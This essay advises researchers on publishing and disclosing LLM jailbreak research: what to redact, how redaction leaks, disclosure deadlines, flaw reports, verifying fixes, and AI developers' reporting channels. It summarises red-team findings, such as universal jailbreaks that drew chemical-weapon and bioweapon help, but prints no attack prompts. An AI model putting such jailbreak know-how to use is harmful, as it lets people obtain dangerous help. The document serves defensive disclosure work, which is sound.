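The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a real attacker's costs. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' harmful answers were accurate. The two models that withstood the tests are not unbreakable. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

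Both sides can use this result. Someone who favours openness can point out that two developers blocked published methods with defences that are also public. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. Someone who favours withholding can answer that attackers could still use the same methods on the other two models, because their developers had not done enough in response to publication.

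The contrast appears even within one company's models. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. This fits Gleave's view that developers began with biology and have not yet given other subjects the same attention.

The tests show that publishing a method is not enough to get it fixed everywhere. They do not show that publication caused the stronger defences. Timm and colleagues attribute those to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, which the companies might have done after private reports alone.

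The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to defeat them. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known flaw and use it to get forbidden biological information. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

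The 7 hours are a better measure of the value of secrecy than that ratio, which also reflects differences between the two systems' safeguards. An expert would have saved roughly that much time if somebody had already published a working prompt for the later system, and the institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. For less protected subjects, publication saves an expert much less. Davies describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An author should therefore ask how well the developer defends the protocol's particular subject, since a model's general reputation for safety may be a poor guide.

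### A rule of thumb

The choice depends mainly on whether developers can fix the weakness and whether attackers already have the method.

| | Method not yet public | Method already public |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers can fix it** | Report it privately and publish after the fix | Publish the findings and warn any developer who is still exposed |
| **Developers cannot fix it** | Withhold the prompts and any detail that would let a reader rebuild them | Discuss the method, but don't release a version that is easier to use or works better |

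These recommendations follow from calculating total misuse. If the method is already public, another paper increases misuse only a little, so publishing can be justified even if it speeds up the fix only slightly. If no fix is possible, publication cannot shorten how long the method works, so any increase in misuse is a net loss. A new and fixable method is worth reporting privately first because the developer can usually start on a fix without attackers learning of the method. If the developer does nothing, a publication deadline can add pressure.

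The author should count a weakness as fixable only if every affected developer can block the method itself, not just one wording of it. A protocol that works on both a hosted and a downloadable model belongs in the bottom row. But if its prompts add very little for the downloadable model, the author can decide based on the hosted model alone.

A prompt should count as "already public" only if attackers can get a version that works now. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well, because developers block widely circulated ones, but they expect the underlying methods to keep working in new wordings. A researcher who rewrites an old prompt to make it work again has therefore made something new, even if the original has been on a forum for years.

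The methods FAR.AI dealt with were public and fixable, but two developers had not blocked them. FAR.AI named the models and published the estimated costs, but it redacted some details of the successful attacks and gave companies the full report before release. Anyone can now press the slower developers to catch up, but attackers can also see which models to try first.

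## Choosing what to redact

Authors rarely need to withhold a whole paper. A paper about a prompt protocol contains a claim, a description of the method, the prompts, the model's replies and some software. Some of these would help an attacker a great deal and others hardly at all, so authors can decide separately whether to withhold each one.

Every redaction takes something away from readers, and a paper with no redactions shows how much. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models keep to the limits in a research brief when a user repeatedly asks them to improve a proposal. The protocol is harmless, so Kruthof released all the briefs, prompts, scoring rules, transcripts and scores. The main measure is how often a model broke a limit that it could still restate correctly. Four of the seven models did this in more than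 half of their runs under pressure when Claude Opus 4.6 scored the proposals, and six did when GPT-5.4 scored them. In another comparison, human raters found problems with 61 of 486 items, while the automated scorer found problems with 26.

The transcripts are public, so anyone who distrusts these scorers can use another. If Kruthof had withheld the transcripts and published one set of scores, readers could not have discovered how much the result depended on the scorer.

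### What each part is worth

The table divides a paper into eight parts. The last column gives the usual choice for a protocol that would add substantial harm and that developers have not yet fixed.

| Part | What a replicator needs it for | What an attacker gains | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Knowing which claim to test | News that the behaviour is possible | Publish |
| Class of method | Comparing the result with earlier work | A direction to search in | Publish if already known; otherwise keep it vague until a fix |
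| Template | Writing new prompts of the same kind | Most of the work, if the blanks are easy to fill | Publish only if the danger lies in the missing words |
| Exact prompts | Repeating the experiment | Text that is ready to paste | Withhold |
| Model outputs | Checking the scores | Any dangerous information in the replies | Publish scores and harmless replies; withhold the rest |
| Automation code | Repeating many runs and finding errors | Speed, and less need for skill | Publish the analysis code; withhold code that writes or sends the prompts |
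| Settings | Getting a similar success rate | Usually little | Publish, unless a setting causes the behaviour |
| Names of affected systems | Testing the same model version | A list of targets | Tell the developers first; name the systems after a fix |

When a protocol draws out dangerous knowledge, its outputs may need more protection than its prompts. A developer may be able to block a published prompt, but if a published reply contains laboratory instructions, people can follow them without using the model. Withholding the prompts but printing the most alarming reply as proof that the prompts work can therefore be a mistake.

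Analysis code is usually safe to publish because it only counts and compares results. Scoring code needs more thought because an attacker could use the scores as feedback while rewording a request. DeLeeuw (2026) acknowledges this risk for the tool presented in *BioRefusalAudit*, which checks whether a model's refusal matches activity inside the model. Any automatic scorer has this problem to some degree, since it saves an attacker from having to read every reply.

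Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent five AI systems 480 prompts each about the misuse of biomedical research. The systems gave away partial technical details far more often than complete procedures, but the researchers warn that a reader might combine such details with knowledge from elsewhere. Similarly, a reader might be able to reconstruct a deleted prompt from a paper's title, template and settings. The author should therefore judge the redacted paper as a whole after deciding on each part.

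### Forms of redaction

The simplest way to redact text is to delete it and mark the gap, preferably with a note on what was there, such as "two prompts removed". Deletion suits names and single dangerous replies, but if the author deletes many passages, readers may lose track of how the experiment worked.

A placeholder replaces only certain words in a prompt and keeps its structure. Zhu and colleagues print templates in which "[RESTRICTED OBJECTIVE]" stands for the harmful goal. Readers can see how the prompts relate without learning which biological agents or procedures they concern.

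Placeholders work if the danger lies in the words they replace. But many jailbreaks are dangerous because of the surrounding wording, so a template that removes only the harmful request would still work once an attacker inserted a new one. Zhu and colleagues hide the biological content and keep the general shape of the surrounding text, which makes sense when the biology is the main hazard but would be the wrong choice for a paper whose new contribution was the surrounding text.

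A harmless substitute replaces the dangerous request with an innocent one of the same form, such as a question about baking bread. It is easier to read than a row of placeholders, and readers can run it. But a model would probably answer a question about bread anyway, so running the substitute doesn't test whether the original gets past a safeguard. Like a placeholder, the substitute can also reveal the surrounding wording.

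Summary statistics replace text with counts, rates or labels. Zhu and colleagues plan to release the label for each reply separately from its text, which would let readers recalculate the results without seeing dangerous material, but not check whether the labels were right. The automatic scorer agreed with the final human labels on 91.2% of 250 replies, but someone who has only the labels has to trust that figure.

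With delayed release, the author withholds the full text until a date or an event, usually the developer's fix. This suits a flaw in a hosted model better than one in a downloadable model, where the flaw may never be fixed. The author also has to name someone to keep the text and decide on its release, or the delay can become permanent because everyone forgets about it.

Authors can use several forms within one dataset. Zhu and colleagues grade replies from 0, a refusal, to 3, a complete procedure, and set a release rule for each grade. Their published counts show how much material each rule would affect:

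| Type of reply | Number out of 2,400 | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or general concepts (grades 0 and 1) | 1,534 | Share after routine screening |
| Detailed but incomplete (grade 2) | 809 | Redact where necessary |
| Complete procedure (grade 3) | 57 | Keep out of unrestricted release |

The first row includes 93 requests that a provider blocked before the model replied. Only about 2% of the replies need to be withheld entirely, so withholding the whole set would keep a lot of harmless evidence from researchers.

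The scheme depends on accurate grades. When Zhu and colleagues checked their automatic scorer against human labels, it missed about 9% of the replies that people judged detailed or worse. An author who released everything with a low automatic grade would release some detailed answers by mistake. Somebody has to read the replies before they are released, at least in the most dangerous subjects.

### How four papers drew the line

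Besides BioDisclose and BioRefusalAudit, two other papers explain what they withheld. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a system for testing the safeguards of language models. *The Relic Condition* (Deng and Liu, 2026) used a language model to imitate the reasoning of two established scholars from their published writing alone.

| Paper | Published or promised | Withheld | The decision in the authors' words |
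|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Redacted templates, scoring rules, code, overall results | High-risk prompts and the most serious replies | "will not be distributed through an unrestricted public repository" |
| DeLeeuw | Code and the two lower-risk tiers of prompts | The highest-risk tier, except to people who sign | "Tier-3 content is behind signed attestation" |
| Shen and colleagues | Overall results and a reference version of the software | Transcripts and attack text | "we release no transcripts, payloads, or synthesis instructions" |
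| Deng and Liu | Outline of the method and the evaluation results | Prompts, skill files and the working software | "withheld so that publication does not itself function as a distillation tutorial" |

Zhu and colleagues give the clearest test for what to release. For each item, they ask whether its scientific value for evaluation or auditing outweighs the additional risk of misuse. They are less clear about the conditions for access. They promise unrestricted release of the sanitised material in an appendix, but in their ethics statement they require users to accept terms before accessing the data. Perhaps the terms cover only the restricted files. A single list of files with the conditions for each would make this clear.

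DeLeeuw's dataset has 75 prompts. The 53 in the two lower tiers, on harmless and dual-use biology, are public. The other 22 are closer to dangerous subjects, and applicants must sign an attestation to get them. The signing requirement discourages casual misuse and creates a record, but somebody planning an attack can sign too. Vetting applicants would be a stronger control, but it may be more work than an independent researcher can do.

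DeLeeuw also chose the Hippocratic License 3.0, which prohibits uses that violate human rights and gives a basis for civil claims against people who break its terms. Common software licences such as MIT and Apache contain no such prohibition. The Hippocratic License could deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is much less likely to stop an anonymous attacker, and a court case would come only after the misuse.

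Tiers can also fail if restricted text remains in a copy the author forgot about. DeLeeuw describes a public dashboard that shows all 75 prompts with their scores, but also writes that the public code repository contains no text from the hazardous prompts. These statements can both be true if the dashboard shows only labels for the restricted tier. Authors who use tiers should check demonstrations, figures and old versions of the code as well as the main dataset.

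Shen and colleagues make two commitments about what to withhold, and they don't quite match. In the table, they promise to withhold all transcripts and payloads, a payload being the text that makes an attack work. A few paragraphs later, they promise to withhold only word-for-word transcripts that contain complete harmful answers, and payloads separated from the rest of the system. The second promise would allow them to publish partial transcripts, or payloads packaged inside the software. Since the paper links to a public version of that software, they should have stated which promise applies to it.

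While developing the work, the researchers found specific flaws in services that people were already using. They reported the flaws to the providers and confirmed the repairs before publication. Even then, they left out the providers' names and the details a reader would need to repeat the attacks.

Deng and Liu withheld their extraction prompts for reasons unrelated to weapons or hacking. They fear that universities or companies will use such imitations to replace scholars without their consent, and a ready-made kit would make that easier. They did publish the eight kinds of reasoning feature they looked for and the functions of the nine modules they built. They call this partial release "an imperfect compromise" and admit that it prevents exact replication. It may also offer little protection from a capable team, since they say the method needs only modest engineering effort.

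Deng and Liu made their other redactions for different reasons. They withheld the two scholars' names to limit exposure, some source texts because of copyright, and comments on one author's unpublished manuscript to protect its later publication. Other authors would do well to separate their reasons in the same way. If they cite safety for every redaction, they may be concealing some ordinary self-interest, and readers who notice may stop believing the safety claims too.

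### A worked example

The cooking assistant with a rule to use metric units can show how an author might redact a complete protocol. Suppose, absurdly, that a temperature in Fahrenheit could hurt someone, and that the assistant gave one in 7 of 20 conversations. The researcher makes a first attempt at a public version:

| Part | Full text | First redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Give every quantity in metric units, whatever units the user writes in." | Unchanged |
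| User requests, in order | "How many cups of flour do I need for eight pancakes?"; "Please double the recipe."; "How hot should the pan be in Fahrenheit?" | [QUESTION ABOUT QUANTITY]; [FOLLOW-UP]; [QUESTION ABOUT TEMPERATURE] |
| Settings | Named model version; temperature 0.7; low reasoning effort; 20 conversations | "A hosted model"; the rest unchanged |
| Scoring rule | A conversation fails if any reply uses cups, ounces or Fahrenheit | Unchanged |
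| Outputs | 20 transcripts | 20 pass-or-fail labels and one transcript of a conversation that passed |
| Result | 7 of 20 conversations failed | Unchanged |

The researcher gives this version to a colleague who has never seen the original and asks for the missing requests. Within a minute, the colleague finds all three in the transcript of the successful conversation. The researcher had checked the assistant's replies for danger but forgotten to check the user's messages. Even without the transcript, the colleague could have guessed the last request, because the word "temperature" appears in one placeholder and "Fahrenheit" in the scoring rule.

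In the second version, the researcher changes the placeholders to [REQUEST 1], [REQUEST 2] and [REQUEST 3], and the scoring rule to "a conversation fails if any reply breaks the instruction about units". She also replaces the transcript with one harmless reply, "Use 240 grams of flour". The colleague can now tell that the requests put pressure on a rule about units, but can't recover their wording.

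This version is safer, but readers can no longer see where the assistant went wrong. The researcher could add that all seven failures came in the final reply. That would help other researchers understand the effect, but it would also reveal to an attacker that the last request matters most. If the first two requests are unnecessary, the added sentence would make the attacker's search much shorter, so the researcher should first check whether they are needed.

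The researcher then records each decision in a redaction log.

| Item | Reason | Holder | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the three requests | A reader could paste them and get the behaviour | Researcher and university data office | 1 February 2027, or when the developer confirms a fix |
| Part of the scoring rule | It reveals one of the requests | Researcher and university data office | Same as the requests |
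| Model version | The developer has not yet fixed the flaw | Researcher and developer | 1 February 2027, or when the developer confirms a fix |
| Transcripts of the 7 failed conversations | They contain unsafe replies | University data office | 1 October 2027 |
| Transcripts of the 13 successful conversations | They contain the requests | University data office | Same as the requests |
| Script that sends the requests | It contains the requests and runs them automatically | Researcher | Same as the requests |

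Two holders are better than one for the most important items, because researchers change jobs and lose laptops. The items have different review dates because they are withheld for different reasons. The requests may be safe to publish once the developer has fixed the flaw, but the fix doesn't make an unsafe reply safe to publish. On each date, the holder should either release the item or write down a new reason for keeping it.

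The log can also leak information. An entry such as "list of temperature units in the scoring rule" would undo the second redaction, so the public copy refers only to "part of the scoring rule". The researcher can keep a fuller private copy for reviewers or an auditor.

### How redaction fails

Sometimes a paper's summary reveals the method. A jailbreak that depends on a single simple idea may take only a few words to describe, and authors often put those words in the title. Deleting the prompts then protects only against people who can't write their own. If that isn't enough, the author also has to withhold the idea, which may leave little to report.

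Results can also help attackers. Zhu and colleagues report how often each kind of prompt succeeded against each named system. Defenders can use these figures to find their weakest area, but attackers can use them to choose a target and a first approach. Earlier research already described prompts of these general kinds, so the new information is mostly the ranking. For a new kind of prompt, the author could give each developer its own figures and publish only an average until the developers have responded.

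Language models may make it easier to fill in what an author has left out. Deng and Liu needed only published texts and an existing model to build imitations of scholars, and senior academics judged the imitations' reviewing and supervision to be up to standard. However, imitating a scholar is a different task from recovering a deleted prompt.

Examples reveal information in less obvious ways. Deng and Liu withhold the names of their two scholars but give their field and the number of books, chapters and papers in one scholar's collection. A specialist might be able to identify that scholar from these details. No single detail identifies anyone, so an author checking one sentence at a time could miss the problem. A colleague from the scholar's field would be better at testing for this than someone outside it.

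Another mistake is to withhold material that is already public. This inconveniences honest replicators and hardly affects attackers, who can use the existing copy. Before redacting, the author should search earlier papers, code repositories and forums for the method. DeLeeuw openly published some weaknesses, explaining in the paper that anyone could observe them through ordinary testing. That is a sound reason if such testing would reveal the weaknesses quickly.

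A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a method is new. The Indian Express reports that some people who discover jailbreaks keep them private so they can use them before AI companies fix them. That is a reason to tell the developer quickly, but a method known only to a few attackers is still not public.

Withholding prompts can also hide weak evidence. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) omits its manually written prompts and prints a harmless substitute. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025) pointed out that most of the researchers are associated with DEXAI, a company that works on ethical AI, and so have a stake in the result. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the models, the choice of prompts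 or the scoring.

Withholding prompts may even make a result seem stronger than it is. Secrecy is evidence only that the researchers thought the prompts were dangerous, or wanted others to think so. But a reader who sees a headline such as Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* may take the secrecy as evidence of actual danger.

An author can reduce this problem by being especially open about everything else. Deng and Liu report that only ten students tried their system and that all ten knew one of the authors personally. Readers can allow for that weakness because the paper states it, but they can't find out whether strangers would have been less impressed, since no other team has the prompts. An author who withholds prompts should publish the number of trials, the failures, the comparison conditions and who did the scoring, and should make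 weaker claims than full replication would support. Reviewers or an outside auditor can examine the withheld text.

### Conference rules and state laws

Conferences have their own requirements. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a paper checklist for authors, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has policies on ethics and open science. An author who plans to withhold prompts or code should read that year's rules before submitting, then ask the organisers how reviewers can see the material, since arranging this before review is much easier than explaining missing material afterwards.

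Two state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also deal with redaction, but they cover developers' safety documents, not researchers' papers. A university researcher publishing a prompt protocol therefore can't cite either law to justify a redaction, and neither law requires the researcher to keep a redaction log. A log is still useful because without one, the researcher may be unable to explain a gap to a reviewer two years later or find the text that was removed.

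## Reporting to developers before publication

Readers of a redacted paper don't need the prompts, but the developer usually needs them to reproduce and fix the flaw. Computer security researchers developed coordinated disclosure for software flaws, but parts of it work badly for prompts.

### The steps in order

1. Stop testing once the results support the claim. If 20 conversations show that a model breaks a rule, another 200 mostly produce more dangerous text to store.
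2. Secure the material. The author moves prompts, transcripts and scripts into encrypted storage, deletes stray copies from shared folders, and writes down who has seen them.
3. Identify every affected developer. A few runs on each leading model, using the mildest request that shows the effect, will usually be enough.
4. Send each developer a report. The first message describes the flaw but leaves out the prompts, because many people may read a general inbox. The author sends the prompts once someone at the company has named a secure way to receive them.
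5. Agree an embargo. Both sides settle the publication date, what the author will publish, and whom each of them may tell before then.
6. Confirm the fix by repeating the original test.
7. Publish the paper, with the dates of the report and the fix, and keep any redactions that are still necessary.

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) covers the software version of this procedure at length.

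Possessing or submitting sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime even when they are evidence of a flaw, so an author should not store them or attach them to a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few give any guidance on this. An author who comes across such images should stop and contact the appropriate authorities.

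### Deadlines in software security

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and helps the affected companies coordinate their fixes. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that from about 20 November that year the centre would publish every new flaw within 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the same limit, but the centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC explains that without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public themselves to force a company to act.

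Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, gives companies 90 days. If a company issues a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, which gives users a chance to install the fix. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* leads to dates like these:

| What the company does | When the team publishes the details |
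|---|---|
| Issues a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Issues a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Asks for the 14-day grace period and issues a fix on day 100 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and none coming within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Has no fix by day 7 for a flaw that attackers are already using, and none coming within 3 days | Day 7 |

Google's Project Zero team adopted deadlines after its researchers had let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. During that time, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Deadlines seem to have worked better. From February 2015 to July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix.

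These are the team's own figures, and companies may respond more slowly to an unknown author than to Google. But the team also says that some companies have prioritized its reports over those with no deadline, which is a reason for other authors to set one.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has been testing a policy of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, that the report exists. For each report, it lists the company, product, date and deadline, and it was still updating the list in November 2026. Willis (2025), introducing the trial, described a delay between one company finishing a fix and the companies that build on its software passing the fix to their users. An author with a jailbreak could make a similar announcement, which would publicly record the date of the report and tell attackers very little if it left out the subject and the method.

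### What to put in a report

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI flaw report. The report would identify the system and when it was tested, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. Tags would help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears.

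How often a flaw appears matters because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. If a flaw appears in 35% of conversations, an engineer who tries the prompt twice has a 42% chance (0.65²) of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the case.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the exact version, the mode, the way the tester reached the model (website, API or another company's product) and the tester's location, because laws differ by place. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Developers and coordinators also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the 12 systems collect this.

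The researcher with the cooking assistant, still supposing that Fahrenheit is dangerous, might send the following report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The assistant stops following a safety instruction about units during a conversation of several turns |
| System | Named model and version, through the API, from the United Kingdom; temperature 0.7; low reasoning effort |
| Dates of tests | 26 to 28 October 2026 |
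| Frequency | 7 of 20 conversations, always in the final reply |
| Policy violated | The developer's ban on temperatures in Fahrenheit |
| Possible harm | A user could obtain a Fahrenheit temperature; two other assistants refused the same request when we asked directly |
| Other systems affected | One model from another developer, which is receiving its own report today |
| Who knows | Three researchers and the university data office; we have published nothing |
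| Evidence | Prompts and 20 transcripts in encrypted storage; please name a secure way to receive them |
| Request | Please acknowledge this report by 10 November and name a contact |
| Publication plan | We will publish the finding on 1 February 2027, or earlier by agreement, and withhold the prompts until we have confirmed a fix |

The researcher sent the report on 3 November, 90 days before the publication date. Under "Possible harm", the researcher gives a comparison that the developer can repeat, which is more useful than calling the flaw "critical". The report presents the publication date as a plan and makes no demands, because an author who offers to delay a paper in return for money may appear to be threatening the company.

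### Why prompts need different treatment

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that machine learning needs its own version of the disclosure process. For prompts, one reason is that developers often can't fix a jailbreak by replacing a single piece of faulty code. They may retrain the model or add a classifier, but either change may only make the jailbreak less likely to work. The researcher and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what counts as a fix, such as the jailbreak succeeding in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

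The usual defence of deadlines also depends on published flaws being hard to exploit. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed software flaws doesn't help attackers much, because each report typically covers only one part of an attack, and turning it into a working attack takes time and skill. A full jailbreak prompt may need no further work. Publishing a prompt also does less to protect users. Someone who learns of a flaw in office software can stop opening certain files, but a person who uses a chat assistant for recipes gains no protection from reading a jailbreak.

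The disclosure deadline should apply to the finding, not the prompts. On the agreed date, the author can publish which model failed, how often, and when the developer heard about it. Threatening to release the prompts as well would give the author more leverage, but only by putting other people at risk.

When a prompt works on several companies' models, an author can send all the reports on the same day and set one deadline, so that no company can keep the others waiting indefinitely. Google Project Zero is wary of sharing reports beyond the company responsible for the fix because, in its experience, this has led to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent choices about whom to include. CERT/CC shares reports with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including companies whose products are not vulnerable. Its approach suits jailbreaks better because each company may have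 to build its own fix, though every extra recipient could leak the report.

Disputes over severity are also more common with AI companies. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with a developer about how serious a flaw is. By contrast, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI writes in AI Frontiers that AI companies listen to his organisation but dispute how serious problems are and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. CERT/CC publishes a company's statement even when the statement contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment. An author could offer to do the same, so that the paper can appear on time even if the dispute continues.

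### Deciding whether a fix is real

A single refusal after the developer's fix is weak evidence that the fix works. The retest needs the same settings as the original test and at least as many runs.

Suppose the cooking assistant fails in 0 of 20 conversations after the fix, down from 7 of 20. If the true failure rate were still 35%, the chance of 20 clean conversations would be 0.65²⁰, or about 1 in 5,500, so something has almost certainly changed. But the flaw may still be there. When a test produces no failures in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is roughly 15% for 20 runs and 3% for 100.

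Even 3% may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The number of clean runs to ask for therefore depends on how much harm one success could do. A researcher can't run thousands of dangerous requests by hand, and probably shouldn't, so the developer is better placed to run the larger test and share the counts.

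Failures may also drop even though the problem has not been fully fixed. The developer might have restricted the researcher's account without changing the model, or blocked only the exact wording of the prompts. It might have fixed the website but not the API, or its own service but not the copy that a partner hosts. The researcher can check by asking the developer what it changed and agreeing on a short second test that uses another account, each affected route and a few rewordings of the protocol. The test should also include some ordinary questions about recipes, in case the change has made the model refuse harmless requests, such as ones about ovens.

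The result applies to the version tested. A later model may fail again, so the protocol is worth keeping and rerunning with each new release.

### When no fix comes

An author who hears nothing should write again, try another contact at the company, and then take the report to an outside body such as CERT/CC or a government institute that tests AI models. CERT/CC can decline a case, so the author shouldn't leave this step until the last week before the deadline. If the deadline passes, the author can publish the finding with a dated record of each attempt to reach the developer.

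A developer may also reply that it does not intend to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero then treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the technical details, which encourages companies to assess reports carefully. Copying that rule for a dangerous prompt would be a mistake. An AI company may reject a jailbreak report because its programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, so a rejection doesn't show whether the prompt is harmless.

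No developer appears to publish how often it ignores jailbreak reports or how long its fixes take, and jailbreaks seem to have no equivalent of Project Zero's record for software. AI Frontiers complains that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of the 48 whose policies mention AI flaws, 65% commit to a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the companies whose policies cover only traditional flaws. They did not measure whether the companies keep to these timetables, but they describe an earlier case in which researchers reported a flaw in several commercial language systems, received little response, and found that most of the providers made no fix at the time.

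### Where five developers take reports

The next table shows how five large developers handled jailbreak reports in August 2026, according to an AI Frontiers article by Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Both have reported jailbreaks and are campaigning for better reporting channels, so they are informed but not neutral. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

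| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | The open programme pays nothing; the bounty is only for accepted applicants who sign an NDA |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Only for accepted applicants who sign an NDA |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | Neither has a place to describe the method; Google guarantees no action |
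| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | The bug bounty excludes problems with the model |

Anthropic's open programme comes closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a comparable route for someone with a biological jailbreak who isn't accepted into a bounty or won't sign its NDA. Some bounties also run for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack.

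OpenAI also has a public form for reporting harmful content, which Longpre and colleagues include in their comparison. They found no provision in it for anonymous reports, sharing with other organisations or later publication. The form may bring a bad reply to the company's attention, but it is poorly suited to negotiating an embargo.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. One report can't show how often SpaceXAI answers, but this one clearly deserved a reply from a person.

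Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that such silence may have a legal motive. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also allow that safety teams may be understaffed or disorganised, and nothing in the October case shows which explanation is right. An author can at least keep a copy of the report and proof of when it was sent, so that the record doesn't depend on the developer.

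Google has said it excludes jailbreaks from its rewards because repairs take long-term work, a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and full prevention may be impossible (Piao and colleagues quote the last two points from its policies). The argument about sessions makes sense in ordinary security, where the victim is usually another user of the system. It is much weaker when the model's reply could help someone hurt people who have never used the model. Full prevention may well be impossible, but software companies fix flaws without expecting to prevent every future attack.

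Whether a company's vulnerability programme accepts a prompt attack depends on what the prompt does. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its programme. A prompt that produces forbidden text may be out of scope, while one that makes an AI system reveal another customer's data is a conventional security problem. According to Piao and colleagues, companies' policies almost always accept reports of unauthorised access to data, but only 3 of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them. An author whose method does both should report the security problem through the main vulnerability programme, which is likely to have more staff. Google sends anyone who reports a security flaw an automated reply with a tracking number, but its feedback button gives no acknowledgement.

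All of these arrangements may change. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to 46 companies' policies between 2018 and August 2025. Authors should read the developer's policy on the day they report the method and save a copy, since the developer could change it during the embargo.

### Reaching the other developers

Reporting a flaw that many AI models share can take a lot of work. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared require between 4 and 20 fields, use different categories, and rarely produce reports that another organisation's software can read. Many of the AI researchers they interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Smaller companies may have none, since 36% of the companies in Piao and colleagues' sample offer no public way to report a flaw.

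In March 2025, the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. An author could ask the first developer they contact to pass a report to the other members. But the public can't see how much the members use this channel, and AI Frontiers asks them to publish that information. Until they do, the author should contact each affected developer directly and treat the Forum as a backup.

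The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Reporting a jailbreak that was found in a laboratory, and that nobody has used to cause harm, is information sharing, so a government accident-reporting form may be the wrong place to send it.

FLARE-AI, which launched as a demonstration in July 2026, is meant to replace many forms with one. The reporter answers six required questions and can fill in up to 30 fields in total. The software produces a standard machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the system named in the report. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, which matters because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

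Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that, at the demonstration stage, their flaw-reporting system delivers reports to only a few organisations. An author can use it to prepare a report, but should then send the file directly to each developer and ask for an acknowledgement.

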